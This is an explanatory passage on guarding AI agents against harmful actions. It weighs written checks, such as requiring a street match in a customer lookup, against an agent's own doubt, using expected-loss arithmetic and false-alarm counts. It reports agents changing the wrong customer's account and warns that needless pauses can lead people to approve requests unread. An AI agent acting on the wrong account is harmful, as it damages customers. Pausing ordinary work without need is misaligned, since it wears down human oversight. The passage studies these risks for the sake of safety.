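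A good check can prevent errors that an agent's doubt would not reveal. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then changed the lookup to require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. Agents completed almost as many tasks as they had without the second customer, provided that the user knew the street and answered truthfully.

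An agent's own doubt could help where nobody has written a check. Suppose an agent knows that one name in 50 belongs to two customers, and that it would pick the wrong one half the time. Even if its search shows no sign of a second customer, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of cancelling the wrong booking. If it loses 500 points for that mistake and 2 for asking a question, it should ask, because acting at once has an expected loss of 5 points. If it loses only 100 points for the mistake, it should go ahead. The agent needs accurate background knowledge and an estimate of the damage to make this calculation, and its stated confidence in an answer provides neither.

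An agent's doubt also has to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions would be harmful, and written checks stop 14 of them. A doubt signal that catches half of the other six and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless actions would prevent three more harms and cause 49 unnecessary pauses. That may be acceptable if each pause is a quick lookup that changes nothing, but if each one interrupts a person, that person may start to approve requests without reading them.

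Situations that nobody foresaw are likely to be the ones least like the agent's training, and this is where RLCR's confidence was least accurate. The theorems on asking for help avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can measure how similar a new situation is to a familiar one. For language-model agents, written checks are currently more dependable than the agent's own doubt as protection against known gaps. That doubt can add protection if developers measure how often it catches harmful actions in unfamiliar tasks and how often it stops harmless ones.
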